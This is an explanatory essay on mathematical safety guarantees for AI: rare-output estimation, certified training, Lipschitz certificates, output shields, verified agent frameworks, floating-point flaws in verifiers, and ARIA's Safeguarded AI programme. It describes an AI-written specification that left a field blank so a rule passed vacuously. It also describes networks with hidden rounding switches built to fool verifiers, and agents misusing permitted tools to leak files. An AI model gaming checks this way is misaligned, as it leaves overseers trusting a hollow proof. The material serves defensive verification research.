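A guarantee can also cover only the parts of a task that an agent demonstrably understands. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first argue against asking for more, because small shortfalls compound over long goals. If an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to succeed at each step, it is only 37% as likely to succeed at a goal that requires 100 such steps in a row. They prove that for any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal, and any margin below 100%, some sufficiently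 long goal exists on which the agent falls short of the best possible agent by that margin.

They therefore certify single transitions, such as "turning the key opens the door". Suppose turning the key works with probability 0.7. A tester gives the agent 100 attempts and lets it aim for either exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, then repeats the offer for each r. The most likely number of successes is 70, so an agent that knows how the door behaves will choose r + 1 when r is below 70 and r from then on. From the switch at r = 70, the tester estimates that the agent is acting on a probability of 70.5/101, or about 0.698.

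For an agent that always makes the better choice, this estimate is off by at most 1/(2 × 101), or about half a percentage point. The bound grows if the agent sometimes chooses badly. With 100 attempts, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from an earlier analysis.

In a maze with 625 positions, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they were at uncertified ones. The guarantee does not cover uncertified transitions, where an agent may fail because it misjudges the world or plans badly.

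As a safety guarantee, this has serious gaps. It shows that the agent predicts a step accurately, but an agent that knows exactly how a door works can still open one it was told to leave shut. The theorem also assumes that no mistake is permanent. The tester must know the true probability of each transition in advance, so the method suits a simulator better than an unfamiliar building.

### Failures too rare to sample

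Running n tests without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 3/n, which is little help if the acceptable rate is one in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that for such rare outputs, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Importance sampling avoids this problem by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the real model, so 500 samples would probably not include it. In an altered, less safe copy, its probability is 1 in 10, and it appears about 50 times in 500 samples. Each appearance is weighted by 1/1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate for the real model is 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

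Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such copies by adding a vector to the model's internal numbers to push it towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed why single answers are misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer, chosen word by word, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

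Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, training the copy's weights to produce the rare event. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the easiest setting to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such events were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. If the method estimates one in 100 million, the true probability could therefore be about one in 6 million.

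Another approach divides a rare event into stages. If one answer in 100 reaches a worrying first stage, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those ends in harm, the probability of harm is one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, which needs no altered copy of the model and devotes more samples to partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm.

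All these methods produce estimates, which can be too low. Suppose an agent might leak a file by email or by uploading it, and the altered copy has learned only to send emails. The samples will contain no uploads, so the estimate will probably leave them out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on very small language models, for which the true probabilities were already known from about four billion random inputs. Methods that search for inputs often found none and returned zero, while another method usually overestimated the probability. Overestimates are preferable for a safety decision.

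### When a probability is enough

A bound on probability is reasonable when the inputs come from a source the developer understands, nobody is trying to cause a failure, and the expected number of failures is tolerable. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 shower valves, each used twice a day, and at most one shower in a million exceeds 45 °C. That allows about seven such showers a year. If a mechanical cut-off keeps the water below 48 °C in those cases, most people would probably accept the risk, but they would not accept the same failure rate if a failure could kill everyone in a building.

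With an adversary, it matters what the probability is about. Compare two claims, where D is a distribution of inputs and r stands for random numbers that the system draws for itself:

- For x drawn from D, the probability that P fails is at most p.
- For every x in X(e), the probability over r that P fails is at most p.

The first claim is useless against an attacker, who can ignore D and choose an x on which P always fails. The second claim still holds on each attempt if the attacker can't predict r, but the risk adds up over repeated attempts.

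Randomised smoothing survives an attacker because the system adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the image, and the theorem covers every image within the radius. The estimates for language models also concern r, but each covers only one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one prompt gives little protection against someone who tries a thousand versions.

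The bound for the emailed file assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues state. A redaction tool that missed private data in 10% of the files used to measure it might miss it every time in files written to fool it.

Testing against an attack doesn't remove the problem either. GS and colleagues also certified one of their controllers under deliberately harmful noise, but that result only bounds how often their particular attack succeeds. KataGo's defenders had similar evidence after the first repair, but a retrained attacker then beat the repaired system.

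A developer can use both kinds of guarantee in one system. For the file agent, the path check can enforce the text version of the folder rule on every input, while a probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance that the agent misunderstands an honest request and deletes the wrong draft.

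## Changing the system so that the proof goes through

Instead of weakening a claim that has failed, a developer can keep the claim and change the system. Suppose a system g receives a number x between 0 and 2 and outputs the same number, so g(x) = x, and suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. The claim is false, since g(2) = 2. If the developer weakens it to cover only inputs up to 1.5, it becomes true, but a quarter of the inputs then have no guarantee. The developer could instead cap the output:

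h(x) = min(x, 1.5).

The original claim holds for h on every input from 0 to 2, but h gives a different answer from g on a quarter of them.

Developers have the same choice with a trained network, although changing it takes more work. They can train it differently, choose an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, check each output and replace the bad ones, or prove that the software around it enforces the rule.

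### Training against verified bounds

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Certified training tries to reduce the worst loss that an adversary could cause by changing each example slightly. For an image x with correct label y, this is

L_worst(x, y) = the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all permitted x′,

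where x′ is permitted if none of its colour values differs from that of x by more than ε.

Calculating this maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so developers use a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, an attack program searches for a damaging x′ and computes the loss there, although a worse x′ may exist. The upper bound comes from interval arithmetic, the method that gave loose bounds for the two-unit network. Suppose that for all permitted changes to a photo of a cat, the intervals put the score for "cat" between 2 and 5 and the score for "dog" between 1 and 3. These intervals do not yet certify the label, because they allow "dog" to score 3 while "cat" scores 2. Training on the upper bound adjusts the weights to push the whole "cat" interval above the "dog" interval.

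Networks trained only on the lower bound are accurate but very hard to verify, while those trained only on the upper bound are easy to verify but less accurate. The best recent methods, as De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains, combine the two. A simple version of the loss is

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds),

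where α is between 0 and 1. AD-CERT, a method that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, changes the first term. It first trains a "teacher" network against attacks alone. The new network then learns to give the same predictions on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original.

Melis and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

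| Training method | Permitted change to each colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only (the teacher) | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% |
| Interval bounds only | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Attacks only (the teacher) | 8/255 | 73.55% | about 0% |
| Interval bounds only | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

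De Palma's own method strikes a slightly different balance at 2/255, with 81.59% correct and 64.43% certified.

At 2/255, the teacher scored about 0% because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher still classified 72.41% of images correctly under a strong set of attacks, compared with 68.39% for the AD-CERT network. The AD-CERT network is therefore slightly less robust against known attacks, but most of its robustness can be proved.

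Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best in training. De Palma attributes this to their smoothness, which makes the loss easier to reduce step by step. After training, developers use a tight verifier for the final check.

A certified accuracy of 65.08% is still far from a universal guarantee. It is the share of test images whose neighbourhoods the verifier has checked, and a user's photo will not be one of them. The developer could run the verifier on each new photo, but this may be slow, since De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

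### Limiting sensitivity by design

SortNet had the best certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%. Its architecture limits how much its outputs can change when its inputs change. The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance.

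Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a known constant leads to a certificate. Measure the size of a change as for randomised smoothing. If the top class scores m more than the runner-up, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

radius = m / (L√2).

The √2 is there because a change could lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. With L = 1 and m = 0.5, the radius is about 0.35.

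Running the network once gives m, so the system can calculate a certificate for every new image and answer "don't know" if the radius is too small. The limit L holds for every pair of inputs, but it concerns only stability. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate shows only that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby images.

The difficulty is keeping L small. The constant for a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can double a change, this bound is 1,024, and a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of only about 0.0003. If no layer can enlarge a change, the bound is 1 however many layers there are. ReLU units never enlarge a change, so the developer mainly has to control the weights between them. Brau and colleagues describe three ways:

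- Add a penalty to the loss for weights that stretch their inputs. This usually gets close to the limit without strictly enforcing it.
- Calculate the weights from other numbers, using a formula that can't produce a stretching layer. For example, the formula can divide a matrix of weights by the largest factor by which it stretches any input.
- Start with matrices that only rotate or reflect their inputs, and design the training so that every update preserves this.

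A small L is not enough, because the margin m may also be tiny. The training loss therefore has to reward large margins, which usually lowers accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a loss with a temperature setting that controls the trade-off between margin and accuracy, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that label the parts of an image.

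In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third way to build networks with up to two billion parameters. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and certified 81.7% against changes of size 36/255. It was trained with extra images from an image generator, and the best network without them reached 85.0% and 73.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with AD-CERT's, because the permitted changes differ. A change of size 36/255 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values moves each value by about 0.65/255.

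On ImageNet, which has many more classes, the largest network reached 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and certified 41.2% of images against changes of the same size. A version trained for changes of size 1 reached 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images and certified 22.4% at that size. Randomised smoothing had already certified a larger share at size 1, though with high confidence rather than certainty.

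Transformers are a harder case because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input values. Similarly, raising x by 0.1 changes x² by about 2 when x is 10 and by about 200 when x is 1,000. Limiting the range of inputs would restore a constant, but that constant might be too large to be useful. Researchers have designed replacements for attention that have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

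### Replacing forbidden outputs

Capping g needed no change to g itself. Melo and colleagues propose the same approach for any model that always finishes its calculation. A program called the judge checks each output. If the output passes, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a default output, which the developer chose because it passes the same check.

The proof is short, because every output is either an answer the judge approved or the approved default. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds for a model of any size. However, the judge has to run every time, and the default may be less accurate than the answer it replaces. Somebody also has to write the rule as a program, which is possible for the folder rule but not for "never causes the user a loss".

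When outputs affect later situations, checking them one at a time may not be enough. Suppose a car is 50 metres from a wall, travelling towards it at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the model proposes holding this speed for another second, a judge that checks only for a crash within that second would approve. The car would then be 30 metres from the wall, too close to stop in time.

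The judge should instead approve an action only if the car could still stop before the wall afterwards, and the default should be full braking. Every approved action then leaves the car able to stop in time, and so does braking. By induction, a car that can stop in time at the start never hits the wall, however long the trip lasts and whatever the model proposes. Engineers call this kind of checker a shield. The older Simplex architecture similarly uses an unverified controller until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, then switches to a certified backup.

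The car's guarantee depends on its distance sensor and the road's grip. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) stresses that shields depend on such assumptions about perception and the environment. It also describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians, and learns to label pedestrians as red lights. Every decision is correct until someone reuses the labels in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians. A shield that relied on those labels would enforce its rule and still let the vehicle hit a pedestrian.

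Some wrappers guarantee that a system will reach its goal, but not that it will do so safely. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a trained controller with a less efficient fallback that provably reaches a goal and stays there. At each step, the wrapper uses an estimate of future reward and a random number to choose which of the two acts. Under the paper's assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal and stays there. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent violations of safety limits, so a warehouse robot could reach its charging station as guaranteed and still hit a worker on the way.

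### Proving the software around the model

A judge can't protect against outputs that bypass it because of a bug in the surrounding software. For AI agents, this software is the framework that turns the model's outputs into actions such as reading files. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that such a framework follows its rules for every action the model could request.

They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a procedure with no content that may return any action of the permitted type. The verifier has to consider every possible return value, so the proof makes no assumption about the model's training, abilities or intentions. It has three parts:

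1. A short specification describes a machine that emits only permitted events, whatever actions it receives.
2. A more detailed description covers how the framework actually handles each action.
3. The proof shows that the two start in matching states, and that every step of the framework, for any action, matches a step of the specification.

By induction, every run of the framework matches a run of the specification, so the framework emits only permitted events. A rejected action has no effect outside the system.

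Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their version accepts four kinds of action. It reads files only inside a chosen workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Claude models wrote the specification and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The proof would hold for a language model of any size. By contrast, α,β-CROWN has to analyze a network's weights, so even small vision transformers are difficult to verify with it.

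The proof doesn't cover harm done through permitted actions. If the approved list includes an email tool, the agent could read a private file in the workspace and email it to a stranger, and both actions would comply with the policy. A stricter policy could also list the permitted recipients, since the recipient is part of the action, but the agent could still send one of them a convincing lie. Moon and Varshney accept that truthfulness and manipulation are outside the method's scope.

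The guarantee becomes weaker as the actions become more general. If the approved list includes a shell, which runs any command the agent types, the proof still holds but rules out very little. To get a strong guarantee, the developer has to limit the agent to a narrow set of actions. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework.

The policy can also be empty. In one test, the template for the safety rules had no place for the kind of data an agent handled. When the AI writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field blank, so the rule about that field's contents was vacuously true. The result passed Dafny and all three checks that Moon and Varshney had added to catch poor specifications.

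Moon and Varshney go too far when they claim that no method acting on the AI itself can give a universal guarantee. The proofs for the ACAS Xu advisories and the vancomycin network give such guarantees for small networks. The claim is closer to the truth for current language models, because proofs about their weights are far from feasible.

### Keeping a guarantee through an update

After changing the system, the developer has to prove the claim again. How much work this takes depends on what the first proof used. If it relied on certified training, the developer has to rerun the verifier on every new set of weights. If a formula prevents the layers from stretching their inputs, the Lipschitz limit still holds after retraining, but the margins may shrink. The proof for a mask or a verified framework remains fully valid because it covers any model.

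Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SAFEADAPT* that a shield can hide that a retrained model no longer behaves safely on its own, because the shield overrides the model's mistakes. Their method keeps the model itself safe by proving the property in advance for a whole region of weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) also uses interval bounds to give guarantees for every set of weights in a region.

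SafeAdapt starts with an agent that is safe on its first task and a list of every state in which some action is unsafe. In each state, the agent's network gives every action a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. Suppose k of the actions are safe and their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1). Then at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(k + 1), so the agent can't choose any of them. For example, if three of four directions are safe, a total above 3/4 for those three guarantees that the agent moves in a safe direction.

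SafeAdapt then uses interval arithmetic on the weights instead of the inputs. It looks for the largest box around the current weights in which this condition provably holds in every listed state. The box gives each weight its own permitted range. The agent can learn a new task with any training method that works in small steps, as long as the developer checks the weights after each step and moves any that are outside their range back to its edge. The first proof covers every version of the agent along the way.

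Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with holes, and they retrained it on a second layout with the holes in different places. All the retrained agents solved the second layout every time, but they differed when they returned to the first:

| Retraining method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Episodes without a fall |
|---|---|---|
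| No constraint | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

Only the last row comes with a proof, and the proof covers only the first layout, so the agent may still fall into a hole in the second. The method also requires a finite list of dangerous states and an agent that always takes its most probable action. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains an agent that is good at the new task. SafeAdapt's performance on the new task dropped modestly on the largest grid (8 by 8).

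### Weakening the claim or changing the system

For g, the two options affect the same quarter of the inputs, but which is better depends on where the inputs come from. If x exceeds 1.5 only once in 1,000 uses, the weaker claim doesn't cover that one use, and the cap changes that one answer. But an adversary who controls x can send 2 every time, so that the weaker claim never applies, while the capped system still never outputs more than 1.5.

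The adversary can also trigger the default on every use, so the developer should consider what harm that would do. The file agent defaults to refusing deletions, and constant refusals would be annoying but harmless. A shower valve that defaults to closing the hot supply would leave the user with a cold shower. But if a medical device stops whenever a reading looks wrong, an attacker could easily hurt the patient by making readings look wrong.

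Sometimes no safe default exists. For example, when a fast intruder is already close and directly ahead, every ACAS Xu advisory comes too late. The developer must either exclude such states from the claim or redesign the system to act earlier.

A weaker claim works well when something reliably keeps the inputs within the claim's limits. For g, the developer could add code that rejects any x above 1.5 and returns an error message. But that code is part of the system, and the error message is the system's output for those inputs. The result is another changed system with a safe default, and it satisfies the original claim if an error message counts as safe.

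Other limits are beyond the developer's control. The maker of a shower valve can write "hot supply at most 60 °C" in the manual, but can't stop a plumber from setting the boiler to 65 °C. A mechanical cut-off is better because the maker can build it into the valve.

The safety rule must also be one that a program can enforce. A program can compare a number with 1.5, but no program can reliably decide whether medical advice is dangerous. The developer therefore can't use a mask to enforce a rule against dangerous advice, and may have to accept a narrower rule or a probabilistic guarantee.

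### What provability costs

One view is that a provable system must be less capable. De Palma writes that verifiability still comes at "a significant cost in standard performance", and the CIFAR-10 results support this. The AD-CERT network's accuracy on unaltered images is 9.5 percentage points lower than its teacher's at 2/255 and nearly 20 points lower at 8/255.

Some loss is unavoidable if the permitted changes are large enough. Suppose a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog are less than 2r apart. The image halfway between them is then within r of both, so a classifier can't be certified to label both photos correctly at radius r. But this argument only applies to images that are very close together and doesn't show that the whole loss in the table is necessary.

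On the other view, systems designed for proof may lose little accuracy. At 2/255, AD-CERT has nearly 12 points more ordinary accuracy and 9 points more certified accuracy than training on interval bounds alone. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, it loses only 0.22 points of ordinary accuracy at the smaller of the two permitted changes. Hu and colleagues found that wider networks improved both kinds of accuracy on ImageNet, although doubling the parameters from one to two billion added only about one point to each at size 36/255.

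The first view seems right so far about recognising difficult images, where accuracy still falls noticeably even for tiny changes. The second is more convincing for rules about actions, because a mask or a verified framework leaves the model's abilities intact and removes only the actions that the rule blocks. If the file agent is allowed to delete files only in Drafts, its user may have to delete a few others by hand. A coding agent without a shell would lose much more, because it needs to run programs and tests that nobody can list in advance.

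## Checking that the proof describes the deployed system

A proof about the shower valve concerns a mathematical description of a network, some pipes and a bather, but the customer buys a device with a chip, a sensor and a motor. Even if every step of the proof is correct, a reviewer still has to check that the description fits the device and the house:

| What to check | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|
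| The device runs the weights and code in the proof | A fingerprint (a short code computed from every bit of a file) differs |
| The chip's arithmetic matches the arithmetic in the proof | Two machines give different outputs for the same input, or an output falls outside the proved bounds |
| The sensors and timing are as good as the proof assumes | Two sensors disagree, or a response comes late |
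| The surroundings stay inside the operating domain | A measurement breaks a stated limit, such as a hot supply at 67 °C |
| The world model allows everything that can happen | Something happens that the model rules out |

A mismatch can go unnoticed for years, because a device that its proof doesn't cover may still behave well.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but chips round their results. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 2^24 (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2^24 therefore gives 2^24 again, and the order of a sum affects its result:

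(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs it processes at once. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented methods that quickly found cases where two verifiers' guarantees were false.

*No Soundness in the Real World* uses such sums as hidden switches, adding a few units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The result of a sum then decides whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. On one graphics processor, a network with such a switch classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

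The verifiers in the study caught that switch, but all ten verifier set-ups missed two others. One depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and again changed the accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. The other depended on a rare order of addition that didn't occur in any of the eight environments tested. The certificates for that network may have been right in those eight environments, but the verifiers' checks gave no basis for ruling out the failure elsewhere.

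These networks were built to deceive a verifier, but Murray (2026) also tested ordinary networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifier compares a network's margin with a limit on its sensitivity. It uses exact arithmetic, and its makers had formally verified its code, but it still issued false certificates for three image classifiers. This happened only for changes of size 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image.

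Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier so that it adds a million to each unit in its last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two steps cancel almost perfectly. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.02 and subtracting it again gives 0. The altered network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of colour photos altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

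The reviewer should find out where the weights came from. If the developer trained the network honestly and the property holds by a comfortable margin, rounding probably won't make it fail. If a stranger supplied the weights, or the margin is tiny, the proof has to cover the rounded arithmetic.

Murray gives a way to account for rounding in simple networks. The new certifier calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within the radius, and adds that amount to the margin it requires. If the old check required a margin of 0.6 and rounding could account for 0.001, the new one requires 0.601. The new certifier takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is a separate Python program that nobody has verified, so a smaller gap remains between what was proved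 and what runs.

A developer can also fix the order of every operation and have the verifier follow it exactly, but this requires information that developers often don't record. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the standard file formats for sharing networks leave out too many implementation details, so a few researchers verify the C code that runs the network instead. Large networks run on graphics processors, which are harder to describe. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that the company SF-Tensor is writing a formal description of PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's processors, to prove that programs for them are correct.

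### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Fixing the arithmetic connects the proof to the chip, but a claim about scalds also needs a connection to the pipes and the bather. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It has to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification.
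- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, people choose the acceptable level of risk by deliberating together.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The strongest certificate is a proof for all inputs. The framework also allows a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, it allows an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

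The words "relative to the world model" are important. Let R be the set of all courses of events that can really happen when the system runs, and M the set that the model allows. The verifier proves that everything in M is safe. To conclude that everything in R is safe, the developer needs a further premise:

every member of R is also a member of M.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making M too large rather than too small where possible. For the valve, the model could let the hot supply jump anywhere between 50 and 65 °C from one reading to the next, although real boilers change more slowly. A proof for this model would cover every boiler in that range, but it would be impossible if the model included jumps that no valve could handle, which it may. Limiting the change to 0.2 °C per second makes the proof easier. But if a second boiler switches on and sends much hotter water down the pipe,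 that event is in R but not in M.

No proof can establish the premise, since it concerns actual plumbing. The developer has to support it with measurements, and any remaining doubt carries over to the guarantee. Let q be the probability that a bathroom does something the model rules out, and p the proved bound on the probability of a scald within the model. Then

probability of a scald ≤ q + p.

If q is 1% and p is one in a million, the total is 1.0001%. Reducing p to zero would make almost no difference, so the developer should work on the world model instead. The framework lets the developer use several world models and assign a probability to each, which helps if one of the models is right.

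Deploying a system can also change the world that the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once human drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may start to drive more aggressively around them. A model fitted to traffic from before the cars arrived would then be wrong.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A device can check some of the proof's assumptions while it runs. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and report anomalies. The plan also describes a design in which the certificate covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together.

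The monitor has to raise the alarm before the assumption fails. Suppose the valve's proof assumes a hot supply of at most 65 °C. The thermometer on the hot pipe may be wrong by 0.5 °C, the supply warms by at most 0.2 °C per second, and closing the hot inlet takes three seconds. Ignoring the tenth of a second between readings, the alarm has to sound at a reading of

65 − 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 63.9 °C.

The supply can then be no hotter than 65 °C when the inlet closes. This replaces an assumption about the boiler's temperature with one about how fast the temperature rises. That is an improvement if the maker knows more about the rate than about the temperature, but the second boiler would violate the new assumption too.

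A monitor detects a fault only when the readings contradict the model. A thermometer stuck at 60 °C gives the same readings as a working one on a very steady boiler. A second thermometer would reveal the fault, unless limescale has covered both. Late responses are easier to detect, because the maker can add a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that starts the backup whenever the main program fails to send a signal on time.

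Some violations of the proof's assumptions become visible only after they have caused harm. A blood test can show that a patient clears vancomycin more slowly than the proof assumes, but the result may arrive after the patient has received too large a dose. Monitoring works best when an assumption fails gradually and the system can respond faster than the danger grows.

The backup has to be safe in every state where the alarm can sound, and its proof must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. If the hot-pipe thermometer is suspect, a good backup would close the hot inlet rather than remix the water using that thermometer's readings. Handing control to a person counts as a backup only if the person has time to act. A driver who is asleep when the car leaves its operating domain may need half a minute to take over, so the proof must show that the car can stay safe for that long.

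### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. David Dalrymple, joint first author of the framework paper, was its first director. Ammann, the current director, says the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

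The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the framework. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

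It then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann says it also changed direction because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current web page, describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call, closing on 31 October 2026, with £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds verified components. The programme ends in late 2027.

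Some work on physical systems continues. The first-round projects are running to completion, and the team on one has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply chain and built mathematical models of the chain's processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists continuing theoretical work, including a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world.

But most of the new funding is for systems whose surroundings are other software and hardware. People designed those surroundings, so an exact description is often available. The new projects could show that AI makes proofs much easier to produce, but they will provide less evidence about whether anyone can write an adequate world model of a hospital or a city.

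### Dickson and Omohundro

Dickson doubts that anyone can check that a safety proof describes the deployed system. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Dickson argues that nobody has deployed a physical system with the kind of proof that advocates describe, one that covers the system's effects on the world. Dickson adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which a proof could start.

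Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied that engineers can design a system so that a proof is possible, just as programmers avoid code that nobody can analyse. They don't have to verify arbitrary existing systems. He also argued that physics already provides firm models. The known laws cover energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, which includes everything in ordinary experience. A chemical bond, for example, involves less than 10 electronvolts. Each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules, which experiments connect to those laws.

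Another participant in the discussion objected that engineers don't derive their models from fundamental physics. They measure how water or steel behaves, fit a model that works in a limited range, and build with a large safety margin to cover what the model leaves out. In practice, someone who knew only the fundamental laws couldn't predict how water freezes under pressure. A defender of Omohundro's view answered that engineers usually know what each approximation leaves out and can make a more exact calculation when they need one.

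Even with complete laws, we wouldn't know how much limescale is in a particular pipe or whether a plumber will swap the hot and cold connections. A proof needs limits on such facts, and somebody has to measure or enforce them. Engineers can often do this for a device they design, because they can add a filter, a mechanical cut-off or a thicker wall until a rough model is good enough. It is much harder for a patient's immune system or a country's politics, which nobody designed or can simplify. Omohundro therefore seems right about many machines, while Dickson seems right about claims that depend on how living bodies respond.

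The two are also partly discussing different goals. When someone asked whether anyone could prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that the aim was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. That means software without security holes, sound cryptography, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. An untrusted AI could design such a system and supply a proof for a trusted program to check. None of this requires a model of society, although an AI could still cause harm outside the protected infrastructure.

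Events have supported Omohundro on how much work proofs would take. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since passed that level, most clearly in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI model Claude to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified. AI now also writes proofs about software. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind took four weeks to prove key security properties of the messaging app Signal's compiled code. The article stresses that this doesn't prove Signal secure, and that people still have to decide what to prove.

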